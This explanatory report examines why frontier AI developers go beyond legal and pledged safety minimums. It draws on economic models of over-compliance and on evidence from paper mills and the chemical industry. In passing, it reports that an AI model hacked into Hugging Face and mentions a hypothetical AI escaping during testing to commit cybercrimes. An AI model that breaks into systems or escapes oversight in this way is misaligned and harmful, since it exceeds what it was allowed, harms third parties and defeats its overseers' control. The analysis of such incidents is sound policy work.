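# When AI developers exceed minimum safety requirements for reputational reasons

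## What counts as doing more than the rules require?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The safety rules they work under are recent and patchy. Some are laws, which a government can back with fines, and some are pledges that the companies signed in public. Several developers also take safety measures that no law or pledge requires, a practice economists call over-compliance. They publish documents on how they handle dangerous capabilities, let outsiders test a model before release, label the images their systems produce, or hold back a model they have already built.

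A *minimum requirement* is the least a developer must do at a given date, under a law or a pledge it has signed. *Over-compliance* means doing more than the minimum requirement in force at that date. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. Signing one goes beyond the law, but the pledge then sets its own minimum, so keeping it is compliance rather than over-compliance. Crediting a company for both making the promise and keeping it would count the same act twice.

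### Four ways of going beyond a minimum

The clearest case is exceeding a law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that legislators had narrowed several categories of incident to events that result in harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the law did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A developer that gives the public a full account of such an event does more than SB 53 requires. So does one that publishes its risk assessments for models it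 uses only in-house, because the law lets companies send summaries of those assessments to the state confidentially.

A company can also exceed a pledge it has signed. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which explicitly allow individual companies to promise more. The pledge covers labels for AI-generated audio and images but apparently not for text. Ee and O'Brien pointed out this gap within days in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A signer that watermarked its chatbot's text would therefore exceed its pledge.

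A developer can also do more than the rules require by acting where no rule exists. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework. Such a framework sets out how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards each level of risk calls for. Neither the law nor the White House pledge required one. The pledge committed companies to red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm, but as Ee and O'Brien observed, it left open how the results should affect a decision to release. Anthropic's policy addressed that question without any minimum standard to meet.

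The last case, acting early on a rule that is coming, is the easiest to overrate. Illinois enacted a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement doesn't take effect until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer that hires an auditor in 2026 is over-complying by the definition above, but because it will soon have to pay auditors anyway, acting early costs it only a year or so of extra fees.

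The same act can count differently for different companies. In September 2026, six firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would bring in an independent external auditor. If OpenAI now hires one, it is keeping that pledge, but Microsoft did not sign, so it would be acting early on the Illinois rule. Company size also matters, because SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that publishes a full framework is therefore doing more than the law requires, while OpenAI is only complying when it does the same.

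Following the same safety rules across the country is weak evidence that a developer wants to do more than the law requires. A developer that follows California's rules for its users in Texas may do so because running a separate, laxer safety process for each remaining state would be awkward. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate, and Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard.

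### How the minimum moved

A practice that exceeds the rules can become a requirement within months. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. No law or joint pledge required it. Four months later, seven companies signed the White House commitments, which made publishing such a report a minimum requirement for every significant new model more powerful than their own previous best.

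Frontier safety frameworks followed about a year later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris, lists the results: new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, a revised one from Google DeepMind, and a progress report from OpenAI. All of this went beyond what the law required at the time, but it was due under the Seoul pledge.

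California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the reporting duty. A company can therefore publish much the same kind of document in 2026 as it did in 2023, but what began as a free choice and then became a promise is now a legal obligation.

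Other legislatures have taken the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that regulation of frontier models should centre on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. The main minimum requirements are listed below in the order they start to apply.

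| From | Minimum requirement | Kind | Core duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Pledge | Red-team models; report publicly on significant new ones | Meant to last until regulation covers the same issues |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Pledge | Publish a frontier safety framework | Standing, not enforceable |
| August 2025 | EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Law; the Code is optional | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most advanced models | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
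| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Law | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new frontier model | In force |
| September 2026 | White House joint commitment | Pledge | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Standing, no enforcement mechanism |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Law | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents | Signed, not yet in force |

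As of December 2026, two of the three laws in the table bind developers. The EU duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission had no power to punish a breach. It can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company that met the duties during that first year was still only complying, because they were already legally binding. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers also signed the Code of Practice. Signing was optional, but the signers use the Code to meet obligations they already have under the Act, so signing is not over-compliance in itself.

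The EU has begun enforcing its AI Act. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). EU duties to label AI-made content also began on 2 August. The extra time for systems already on the market ended on 2 December (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*), so a provider that labels its images now is meeting a legal requirement rather than acting early, as it would have been in June.

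New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Davis Polk explains that from then on, large developers must implement, publish and follow their frameworks. A developer that already does so in California will not have much left to change.

Some pledges require little beyond what companies already do. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, observed that companies were already taking some of the steps in the September 2026 commitment, or had promised them before. The newest pledge is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and five other companies signed on 9 November. Its signers will support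 independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements." A company can sign a clause like that without changing anything. Even if the pledge doesn't lead companies to do more now, it may make it harder for them to retreat later.

SB 53 makes over-compliance harder to define because it sets almost no standards for what a framework must contain. A developer has to describe how it sets danger thresholds and applies safeguards, and then follow its own description. The stricter the framework a company writes, the higher its own legal minimum. The law encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but does not require them. Every large developer must now have a framework, so having one no longer sets a company apart, and over-compliance depends on what the framework contains.

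### Why a reputational motive is hard to prove

A company acts for reputation to the extent that it would stop if no outsider could ever find out. This definition is almost useless as a direct test, because nobody can observe how a company would behave in permanent secrecy. The company's own explanation helps little, because an executive who cares only about the firm's image has every reason to claim the same convictions as a sincere one. Motives can also be mixed, as when a safety team believes in a test that the finance department tolerates because customers like it.

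A reputational motive has to be inferred from indirect evidence. Four signs suggest one: the practice is visible to outsiders; the company times it to public attention; the company aims it at an audience that can reward it, such as customers, investors, recruits or regulators; and the practice lapses when nobody is looking.

Visibility is the weakest of these signs of a reputational motive, since a company that wants rivals to learn from its mistakes also has to publish them. A lack of visibility is stronger evidence that the motive is something else. Much of the work of protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) happens out of public sight, so companies probably spend on it for reasons other than reputation. They may be protecting core intellectual property, which is how the 2023 White House commitments class those weights.

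Timing can also mislead. Companies published a burst of frameworks around the February 2025 summit, which was the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. The timing therefore doesn't by itself show that they wanted attention from the ministers and journalists there. Inferring a motive from timing requires first checking whether a rule or pledge set the date. The intended audience is also hard to infer, because a published document reaches everyone at once. Identifying that audience takes further evidence, such as a sales pitch built on the document.

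A lapse when no one is watching is the best evidence of a reputational motive because it comes closest to the definition, but it is also the hardest to detect. Wildeford argues that companies often make bold ethical promises under public scrutiny and quietly walk them back when market conditions or strategic interests shift. His example is Google, which renounced AI for weapons and surveillance in 2018 after its employees protested against a military project, and formally dropped the promise in 2025. The promise fits the signs of a reputational motive well because it was public, followed a protest, and had an audience that included staff who could quit. The retreat is weaker evidence because Google cited competition and a changed geopolitical landscape, and a company may abandon a sincere promise when keeping it becomes a greater disadvantage. A lapse supports a reputational reading only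 if it follows a fall in attention while the disadvantages of keeping the promise stay roughly the same.

### Rival explanations

Conviction is the obvious alternative to reputation as a motive. Some of the people who run these companies say the danger is serious, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower development of the technology his company sells. If a company adopts a practice out of conviction, it should also put money and effort into safety work that nobody outside sees, and should keep doing so after public attention fades.

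Courts decide whether a company was negligent partly by looking at what similar companies do, Wildeford explains, so a safety practice that becomes common can become the standard for everyone. A company that fears liability, rather than damage to its reputation, will therefore want to match its peers and keep records that prove it, whether or not the public ever reads them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims," and that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack.

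Safety work can also make a better product. Red-teaming finds faults that paying customers would otherwise find, and a company would pay for that part of the work even if no one outside knew about it. The White House commitments mix motives in a single sentence, justifying red-teaming as necessary for successful products, public trust in AI, and national security.

Finally, a company may hope to shape the law. If it already publishes a framework, it gains from a statute that requires frameworks and nothing more, because its rivals must catch up while it carries on as before. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien asked whether the White House pledge would be a building block for regulation or a blocker. SB 53 provides some evidence for both. Anthropic backed the bill, which required other companies to adopt a practice Anthropic had pioneered. But *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*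 (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the text, with legislators dropping mandatory audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This motive overlaps with the reputational one, since lawmakers are also an audience. Timing should help distinguish the two, because a company that wants to steer a bill has less reason to keep up the display once the bill has passed.

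On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its reasons are hard to separate. The next day, its president signed the joint commitment at the White House, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the company needed to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety." That same day, California's attorney general served the company with a subpoena in an investigation that covers the Hugging Face hack. The halt was visible and came at a time of intense attention, and Altman's remark suggests that the public was one audience for it. But a company under investigation also had legal reasons for caution, and its engineers may have found a fault. The halt may not have been over-compliance at all, because SB 53 made it a legal duty if OpenAI's own framework called for it.

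Internal company records could distinguish between these explanations better than any public act, and a few have begun to surface. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI left staff concerns about model cybersecurity unaddressed months before the hack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry that may produce more records, and the class action may too.

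## Why would a profit-seeking company do more than it must?

Company records reveal motives one firm at a time. Economists, thinking mostly of polluting factories, have asked more generally when a firm that cares only about profit would exceed the rules, and how it would then behave. Their work yields six mechanisms, which differ in which practices they lead a company to adopt, how far it takes them and when it stops. An outsider can therefore sometimes tell the mechanisms apart without seeing the company's internal records.

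### Buyers who pay more for safety

Arora and Gangopadhyay (1995), in *Toward a theoretical model of voluntary overcompliance*, consider buyers who all prefer a cleaner product but differ in how much extra they will pay for it. In their model, two firms choose how clean to be and then set their prices. If they chose the same level, buyers would go to whichever was cheaper, and a price war would eat up the profits. The firms do better when one sells a clean product at a premium and the other sells a dirtier one at a low price. The cleaner firm exceeds the legal minimum without anyone threatening it. Innes and Sam (2008) describe this motive as wanting to attract "green consumers."

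A stricter minimum can then make both firms cleaner, even if only the dirtier one falls short of it. The dirtier firm has to improve, which makes the two products more alike and puts pressure on the cleaner firm's price. The cleaner firm can restore some of the difference by becoming cleaner still. This result depends on assumptions about costs and competition, and under other assumptions the cleaner firm responds to the same standard by cutting its quality.

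If developers make AI safer because buyers will pay more for it, we would expect them to choose safeguards that buyers can notice, such as protection for customer data. We would expect them to keep improving those safeguards until even the most demanding buyers won't cover the cost of the next improvement, and to stop making the extra effort when rivals catch up or buyers lose interest.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, doubts that green marketing explains why a firm would adopt a cleaner manufacturing process, or make a cleaner intermediate product that another firm builds into its own. The case of intermediate products matters for AI because many people use frontier models through other companies' apps. Lyon (2003), in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, also judges the role of green marketing in American industry to be modest.

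*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies that pay a developer for access to a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agencies and the developer can pay for more safety training, though each addition prevents fewer accidents than the last. Competition pushes the agencies to invest more than would maximise their industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The developer may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit of its safety work.

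*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about insuring frontier AI, reports a similar pattern in older theories of product safety. In these theories, firms with very similar products compete for customers by being safer, sometimes excessively so, while firms with more distinctive products act more like monopolists and take less care.

A badly placed minimum standard can weaken the developer's incentive further. In the simplest case in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a developer brings a product to some level of safety and an app maker then raises it. Suppose revenue is twice the final safety level, the two companies split it evenly, and each pays the square of its own improvement. With no rule, each adds 0.5 and the product reaches a safety level of 1. Now suppose a law requires app makers, but not developers,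 to reach 0.9. The developer can stop investing because the app maker must reach that level anyway. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while safety falls from 1 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off. Tsoy, who assumes a different cost structure and adds competition between app makers, does not find the backfire, so whether a standard would have this effect needs to be checked case by case.

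### A safeguard as a signal

In Arora and Gangopadhyay's model, buyers can tell which product is cleaner, but people outside an AI company usually cannot tell how careful it is. They have to infer this from what the company does in public, and the inference is reliable only if those actions are harder for a careless company to take than for a careful one.

Suppose a developer can invite outside testers to examine its models and publish what they find. This costs a careful developer 2, mostly in staff time. It costs a careless one 6, because the testers find faults that it must fix or explain. If a reputation for care is worth 4, the careful developer gains 2 by inviting the testers and the careless one would lose 2. Only the careful developer invites them, so the public can tell the two apart. If the reputation is worth 7, the careless developer also gains, by 1, so both invite testers and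 the public can't tell which one is careful.

The public can therefore learn from the safeguard only while the reward is between 2 and 6. If greater public enthusiasm for safety pushes the reward above 6, that information is lost, although the careless developer then at least submits to tests.

This calculation assumes that the public gives the full reward to every company that invites testers, however many of them are careless. A more sceptical public would discount the reward. Suppose six of twelve developers are careful and a full reputation is worth 7. If one careless developer joins the careful ones in inviting testers, six of the seven are careful, so the public values each at six-sevenths of 7, or 6. That just covers the careless developer's cost, so a second has no reason to join. Inviting testers is then a less reliable sign of care, but still an informative one. Once a full reputation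 is worth more than 12, even the half that remains when all twelve invite testers exceeds 6, so they all do.

Widening the gap between a safeguard's burden on careless companies and its burden on careful ones protects the signal better than raising the reward does. If a careless company can write a policy document as easily as a careful one, the document doesn't show which company is careful, however large the reward. Imitation is harder when testers choose their own methods and publish without the company's approval. A careful company that wants to stand out should therefore pick safeguards that would be painful for careless rivals, and go just far enough to deter them from copying. It should lose interest in a safeguard once every company has it.

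Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They call a statement or action a costly signal if the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for failing to make good on it. They distinguish four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, for example to test AI models, that is embarrassing to break.
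- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when someone builds a testing facility.
- Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. An example is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

"Decoding Intentions" includes among its private-sector cases Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. The paper classes the possible revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. But outsiders could hardly check how much revenue that was, or whether Claude had been ready to sell. A company with an unfinished product could have announced the same delay and given up almost no revenue.

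Signals can also become less reliable over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties it describes also apply to companies. The gain from breaking a promise may grow until it exceeds a penalty that seemed large when the promise was made. New people may also take over, or the people who made the promise may change their aims. If a careful developer becomes careless under new management, the testers in the example above cost it 6 instead of 2, which is more than the 4 its reputation is worth, so it will send them away.

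### Showing a regulator that a tougher rule is affordable

A company may also exceed the minimum to influence a government. In Denicolò's theory, two firms can use either a dirty technology or a clean one that costs more, and one firm, the leader, is better at using the clean one. Both firms know how expensive the clean technology is. The government does not, and given what it knows, it would rather not make the clean technology compulsory. The leader can switch early and accept lower profits for a while. If the government concludes from this that the clean technology is affordable and requires it, the rival's costs rise by more than the leader's.

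In one of Denicolò's numerical cases, the leader's profit is set at 100 when both firms use the dirty technology. If the clean technology is expensive, that profit falls to about 56 while only the leader is clean, then rises to about 127 once the law requires both firms to be clean. The leader gives up 44 to gain 27, so switching early is profitable only if the period after the law counts for more than about 1.65 times as much as the period before it, perhaps because it lasts longer. If the clean technology is cheap, switching early costs the leader nothing in this case, and it always switches.

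Below 1.65, only a leader with low costs goes first, so the government learns the truth about costs. Above it, a leader with high costs sometimes goes first as well. The government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good, which Denicolò calls "over-overcompliance." He describes the conditions for the mechanism as restrictive. The leader must profit from the rule even though its own costs rise, the rule must be worthwhile only when compliance is cheap, and the government must start out too pessimistic to act.

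Two companies seem to have met those conditions. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its fuel standards on it. California adopted tough new rules, although the industry's trade association opposed them, and the market then became more concentrated. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but by the 1970s its patents had expired and its margins were low. In 1988, when an international treaty required only a 50 percent cut, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. Two years later, governments agreed on a full phase-out. Lyon writes that DuPont, which had a substantial lead in substitutes, benefited more than any other company.

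Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a company would accept a rule that raises its own costs. A firm that undercuts its rivals on price loses money now in the hope of driving them out later. Raising their costs is profitable at once, even if they stay in the market, because they cut output and the firm can charge more or sell more. A mandatory product standard, they note, may exclude rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

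Their condition compares the two cost increases. For a large firm with many small rivals, and with demand for the product unchanged, the rule pays if

rise in leader's average cost ÷ rise in rivals' marginal cost < 1 ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × r))

Here s is the leader's market share, d is how strongly buyers respond to a change in price, and r is how strongly the rivals' output responds. If the leader has half the market and both responses equal 1, the right-hand side is one third. The leader then gains if the rule raises its average cost by less than a third of the increase in its rivals' cost of making one more unit.

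A company that exceeds safety requirements to disadvantage its rivals would choose a practice that it already carries out cheaply and they find hard. It would lobby for a law requiring that practice, and go no further than the standard it wants, before or after the law passes. Anthropic's support for SB 53 partly fits this pattern. But the law's heavier duties fall only on large developers, so it does little to hold back small challengers. Any advantage over large rivals depends on how hard they find it to write and follow a safety framework, and most of them had already published one.

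### Doing just enough to keep a law away

Companies can also exceed current rules to avoid new ones. In the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, citizens have to organise and pay for a campaign, and they do so only if the law they expect is worth the trouble. An industry can make campaigning less worthwhile by giving them part of what they want in advance.

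Suppose a law would bring citizens a benefit worth 10, and winning it through a campaign would cost them 7. If companies do nothing, citizens gain 3 by campaigning, so they campaign. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth 3, the law would add only 7, which no longer exceeds the cost of a campaign. Citizens then have no reason to campaign, and companies have no reason to provide more. If a campaign cost only 4, companies would have to provide 6 to prevent one. If it cost more than 10, companies would provide nothing.

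Lyon argues that the public is unlikely to lose from this kind of bargain, because citizens can still campaign if the voluntary effort falls short. In the example, citizens end up 3 better off either way. But the companies get all the savings from avoiding a political fight, and the product is less safe than the law would have made it.

Lyon is more worried about government-sponsored voluntary programmes. In the United States, these have tended to appear when political resistance blocked anything stronger. If an industry expects a mild programme to follow a bill's defeat, it has more reason to fight the bill and less reason to regulate itself beforehand. The White House's AI pledges could have the same effect on companies weighing up a bill in Congress.

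If companies are trying to forestall a law, we would expect them to address whatever potential campaigners are angriest about, to act together, and to do just enough to keep those people from campaigning. We would also expect them to do less when the threat of a law recedes. As Denicolò points out, companies with this motive would prefer that the tougher law never pass, whereas companies using a safeguard as a signal to raise their rivals' costs may lobby for it. Lobbying records can therefore be used to distinguish the two motives, even when they lead to the same safeguard.

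### A margin for error

Some companies may over-comply simply to avoid breaking the limit by accident. Suppose a factory may emit 100 units a day, and its daily emissions vary by chance around the level it aims for, with a standard deviation of 10. If it aimed for 100, it would break the limit on half of all days. To keep breaches to about one day in forty, it has to aim for 80. An observer who saw only the average would credit the factory with emitting a fifth less than the law allows. With equipment that halved the variation, it could aim for 90 and face the same risk of a fine.

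AI developers face the same kind of uncertainty when they test for dangerous capabilities, because the result depends partly on how hard the testers try. A company whose rules forbid releasing a model above some danger threshold may stop well below it in case the tests missed something. This margin should be wider when tests are less reliable and penalties are heavier, and the company has reason to keep it even if only the enforcer is watching. A company that writes its own limit, as SB 53 allows, can also get a margin more easily by promising less.

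### One company's accident, everyone's loss

After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association ran a survey and found that people trusted the industry about as little as they trusted the tobacco industry. Companies with no connection to Bhopal had also lost public trust. Lyon recounts that the association responded with Responsible Care, a joint programme that every member had to follow.

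A shared reputation gives each company a reason to take care, but that reason is usually too weak. Suppose that a safeguard costs a developer 4 and cuts the chance of a disaster by 25 percentage points, and that a disaster would cost each of five developers 10. A developer that paid for the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only 2.5, so it declines, even though the five together would save 12.5. If only two developers shared the same total loss of 50, each would stand to lose 25. The safeguard would then save each of them 6.25, and either would pay for it alone.

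A company that fears its rivals' accidents is likely to favour practices that lead other developers to improve too, such as common standards and published methods, and to put pressure on those that lag behind. It is likely to keep exceeding the requirements as long as enough other developers do. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic describes its approach as a "race to the top," meant to push all the labs to make AI safer. A company with this fear would describe its approach that way, but so would one that wanted to raise its rivals' costs.

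The six mechanisms are easiest to tell apart when circumstances change. The table shows what each implies for a practice that currently goes beyond what the law requires.

| Reason for the practice | Threat of a law fades | Law requires the practice | All rivals adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay more | Continues | Leader may go further to stay ahead | Premium disappears |
| Signal of care to the public | Continues | No longer informs | No longer informs |
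| Raising rivals' costs | Loses its purpose | Goes no further | Little advantage left |
| Forestalling a law | Shrinks | Falls back to what the law requires | Threat of a law recedes |
| Margin for error | Continues while the old limit stands | New margin above the new minimum | Continues |
| Shared reputation | Continues | Companies can lean on the law | Continues, but each is tempted to slip |

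### Why visible safeguards come first

All of these mechanisms except the margin for error depend on what people outside the company believe. Customers, campaigners and legislators can respond only to what they observe, so a safeguard they don't see doesn't improve the company's reputation, even if it prevents many accidents.

Reputation also affects how a company divides its safety budget. Suppose a million dollars will buy either a published test that removes one unit of risk or internal monitoring that removes three. If the test earns $1.2 million in goodwill and the monitoring earns none, a company that cares only about reputation will buy the test, even though the monitoring would remove three times as much risk to the public.

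Publicity can lead a company to do more than the law requires. When the US government first published figures on factories' toxic releases, outsiders could compare companies' pollution, and the chemical company Monsanto discovered that it was one of the country's largest polluters. It had broken no environmental standard, yet its chief executive pledged to cut toxic air releases by 90 percent by the end of 1992, according to *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, an article in the magazine *Resources*.

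Who needs to see a safeguard depends on what the company hopes to gain from it. A company that wants to earn a premium has to show the safeguard to buyers, but to persuade a regulator that a rule is affordable, as Denicolò notes, it only needs to show the regulator, and a confidential briefing may be enough. A developer that gives officials detailed evidence and tells its customers nothing is probably not after a premium.

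Visibility can also discourage honesty. Anthropic was unusually open about the disturbing behaviour of its Claude Opus 4 model in tests, and Fortune suggested that the reaction could make other companies less forthcoming about theirs. At least in the short run, a company looks more careful if it publishes its safety procedures but not its failures. In the extreme case, called symbolic compliance, a company adopts the visible form of a safety practice without the substance. Outsiders can see how long a safety report is much more easily than they can judge the quality of the tests behind it.

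### Where the models fit AI badly

The theories come from industries structured differently from frontier AI. Salop and Scheffman assume one large firm with small rivals that take its price as given. Frontier AI has a handful of large companies that can respond to each other, so a developer that tries to raise its rivals' costs may provoke them into lobbying for a rule that suits them better.

Having few companies also makes it hard to judge them by results. Regulators can compare airlines over millions of flights, but there have been too few major AI accidents to rank five developers by their records. Outsiders have to judge practices instead, which makes reputations easier to fake. One advantage of concentration is that it encourages safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that this research is largely a fixed cost, which a firm pays before it sells anything.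 With more competitors, each firm has fewer sales over which to spread that cost.

A more serious problem is that the worst harms may fall on people who never bought the product. The same article contrasts an AI coding agent that introduces a bug and shuts down its customer's systems with an AI model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Customers have good reason to avoid a developer after the first accident, so market pressure can partly replace legal liability. The victims of the second are not customers, so they cannot punish the developer by switching to a competitor. They can sue, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent for the largest disasters.

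The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Its example of harm to third parties is an AI system that lets people create sexual images of others without their consent, where the person harmed is not the paying customer. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of his analysis, so his finding that competition can encourage safety covers bad advice and offensive output but not a cyberattack on a third party.

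Buyers also cannot check much of what they would be paying for. A company can test whether a chatbot answers customers politely, but it cannot easily find out whether the underlying AI model would help a stranger build a weapon, and it may see little commercial reason to pay to find out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research in which firms tend to fall further below the level of care that would be best for society when buyers can see less of a product's safety. Outside testers could provide this information if they had enough access to find what a careless developer would rather hide.

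## What happened when firms in other industries exceeded the rules?

These theories are easier to test on factories than on AI developers, because American regulators have collected pollution figures from individual plants for decades. Researchers can compare what a plant released with what its permit allowed, and track it from year to year. The best evidence comes from paper mills and chemical plants. Nuclear power is the most admired example of industry self-regulation, but the evidence there is thinner.

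### Paper mills far below their limits

Paper mills pollute rivers mainly with organic waste, which uses up oxygen as it decays, and suspended solids. Each mill's permit caps both. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large American mills in 28 states over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. The average mill released 38 percent of the organic waste its permit allowed and 31 percent of the solids. In a typical month, about 1 percent of mills broke a limit.

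After a state fined one mill, discharges across the state fell by about 7 percent over the following year, even though fines ought to matter little to a mill that is at 38 percent of its limit and has nothing to correct. The states issued only 39 fines for these pollutants in the whole period, and half were for $9,000 or less.

Most of the reduction came from mills that were already complying. If mills are ranked from cleanest to dirtiest, a mill a quarter of the way up releases about 17 percent of the organic waste the law allows. After a fine elsewhere in the state, that figure fell by 2.6 percentage points. It fell by 4.1 points for a mill nine-tenths of the way up, which releases 75 percent of what the law allows.

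The margin for error described in the previous section explains this. Mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms, often in outdoor basins, and a change in temperature or acidity can upset the process. About half of all breaches of the organic waste limit happened at mills that usually released less than half of what they were allowed. When a neighbour is fined, managers at such a mill learn that their next accident may cost money, so they aim to release less. Shimshack and Ward checked this by estimating each mill's risk of an accidental breach from its own history. Mills at greater risk of breaching the organic waste limit cut that waste more after a fine. The drop in solids seems to have been largely a side effect, because the same treatment removes both.

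This is fairly strong evidence, because the mills did not choose to be in the group that reacted. Shimshack and Ward compared each mill's discharges after other mills were fined with its own usual discharges. When they reassigned the fines to mills at random, the effect almost disappeared. The mills report their own discharges, but employees who falsify the figures risk prison.

The regulator's reputation drove these cuts. A state that had recently fined someone looked more likely to do it again. In an earlier paper, *Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward found that a fine also reduced the rate of violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. The effect fades quickly after about twelve months, so a regulator has to keep enforcing to maintain the extra caution. Fines explain only the movements around the average. Shimshack and Ward do not try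 to explain why the typical mill stayed so far below its limit for 14 years, and customers, neighbours or indivisible equipment could all be part of the answer.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, and the programme was much more openly about reputation. The share of the public that viewed the industry favourably had fallen from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Under them, a company had to run a programme for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much waste to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could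 expel a company that fell short but had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with the norm for its size and product. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 only companies outside the programme improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old rate.

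A comparison like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join, a problem known as selection bias. Suppose a programme has no effect, and careful companies cut pollution by 6 percent a year while careless ones cut it by 2 percent. If eight in ten members are careful but only two in ten non-members are, members will average 5.2 percent and non-members 2.8 percent, so the programme will appear to have nearly doubled the rate of improvement. If mostly careless companies join, a programme with no effect will look harmful, and one that reduces pollution may appear to do nothing.

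King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care were larger, better known and more polluting than other companies making similar products. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that good firms join. Dirty companies had more to learn from the programme and more to hide. Membership made companies look alike from outside, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen," and after an accident a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

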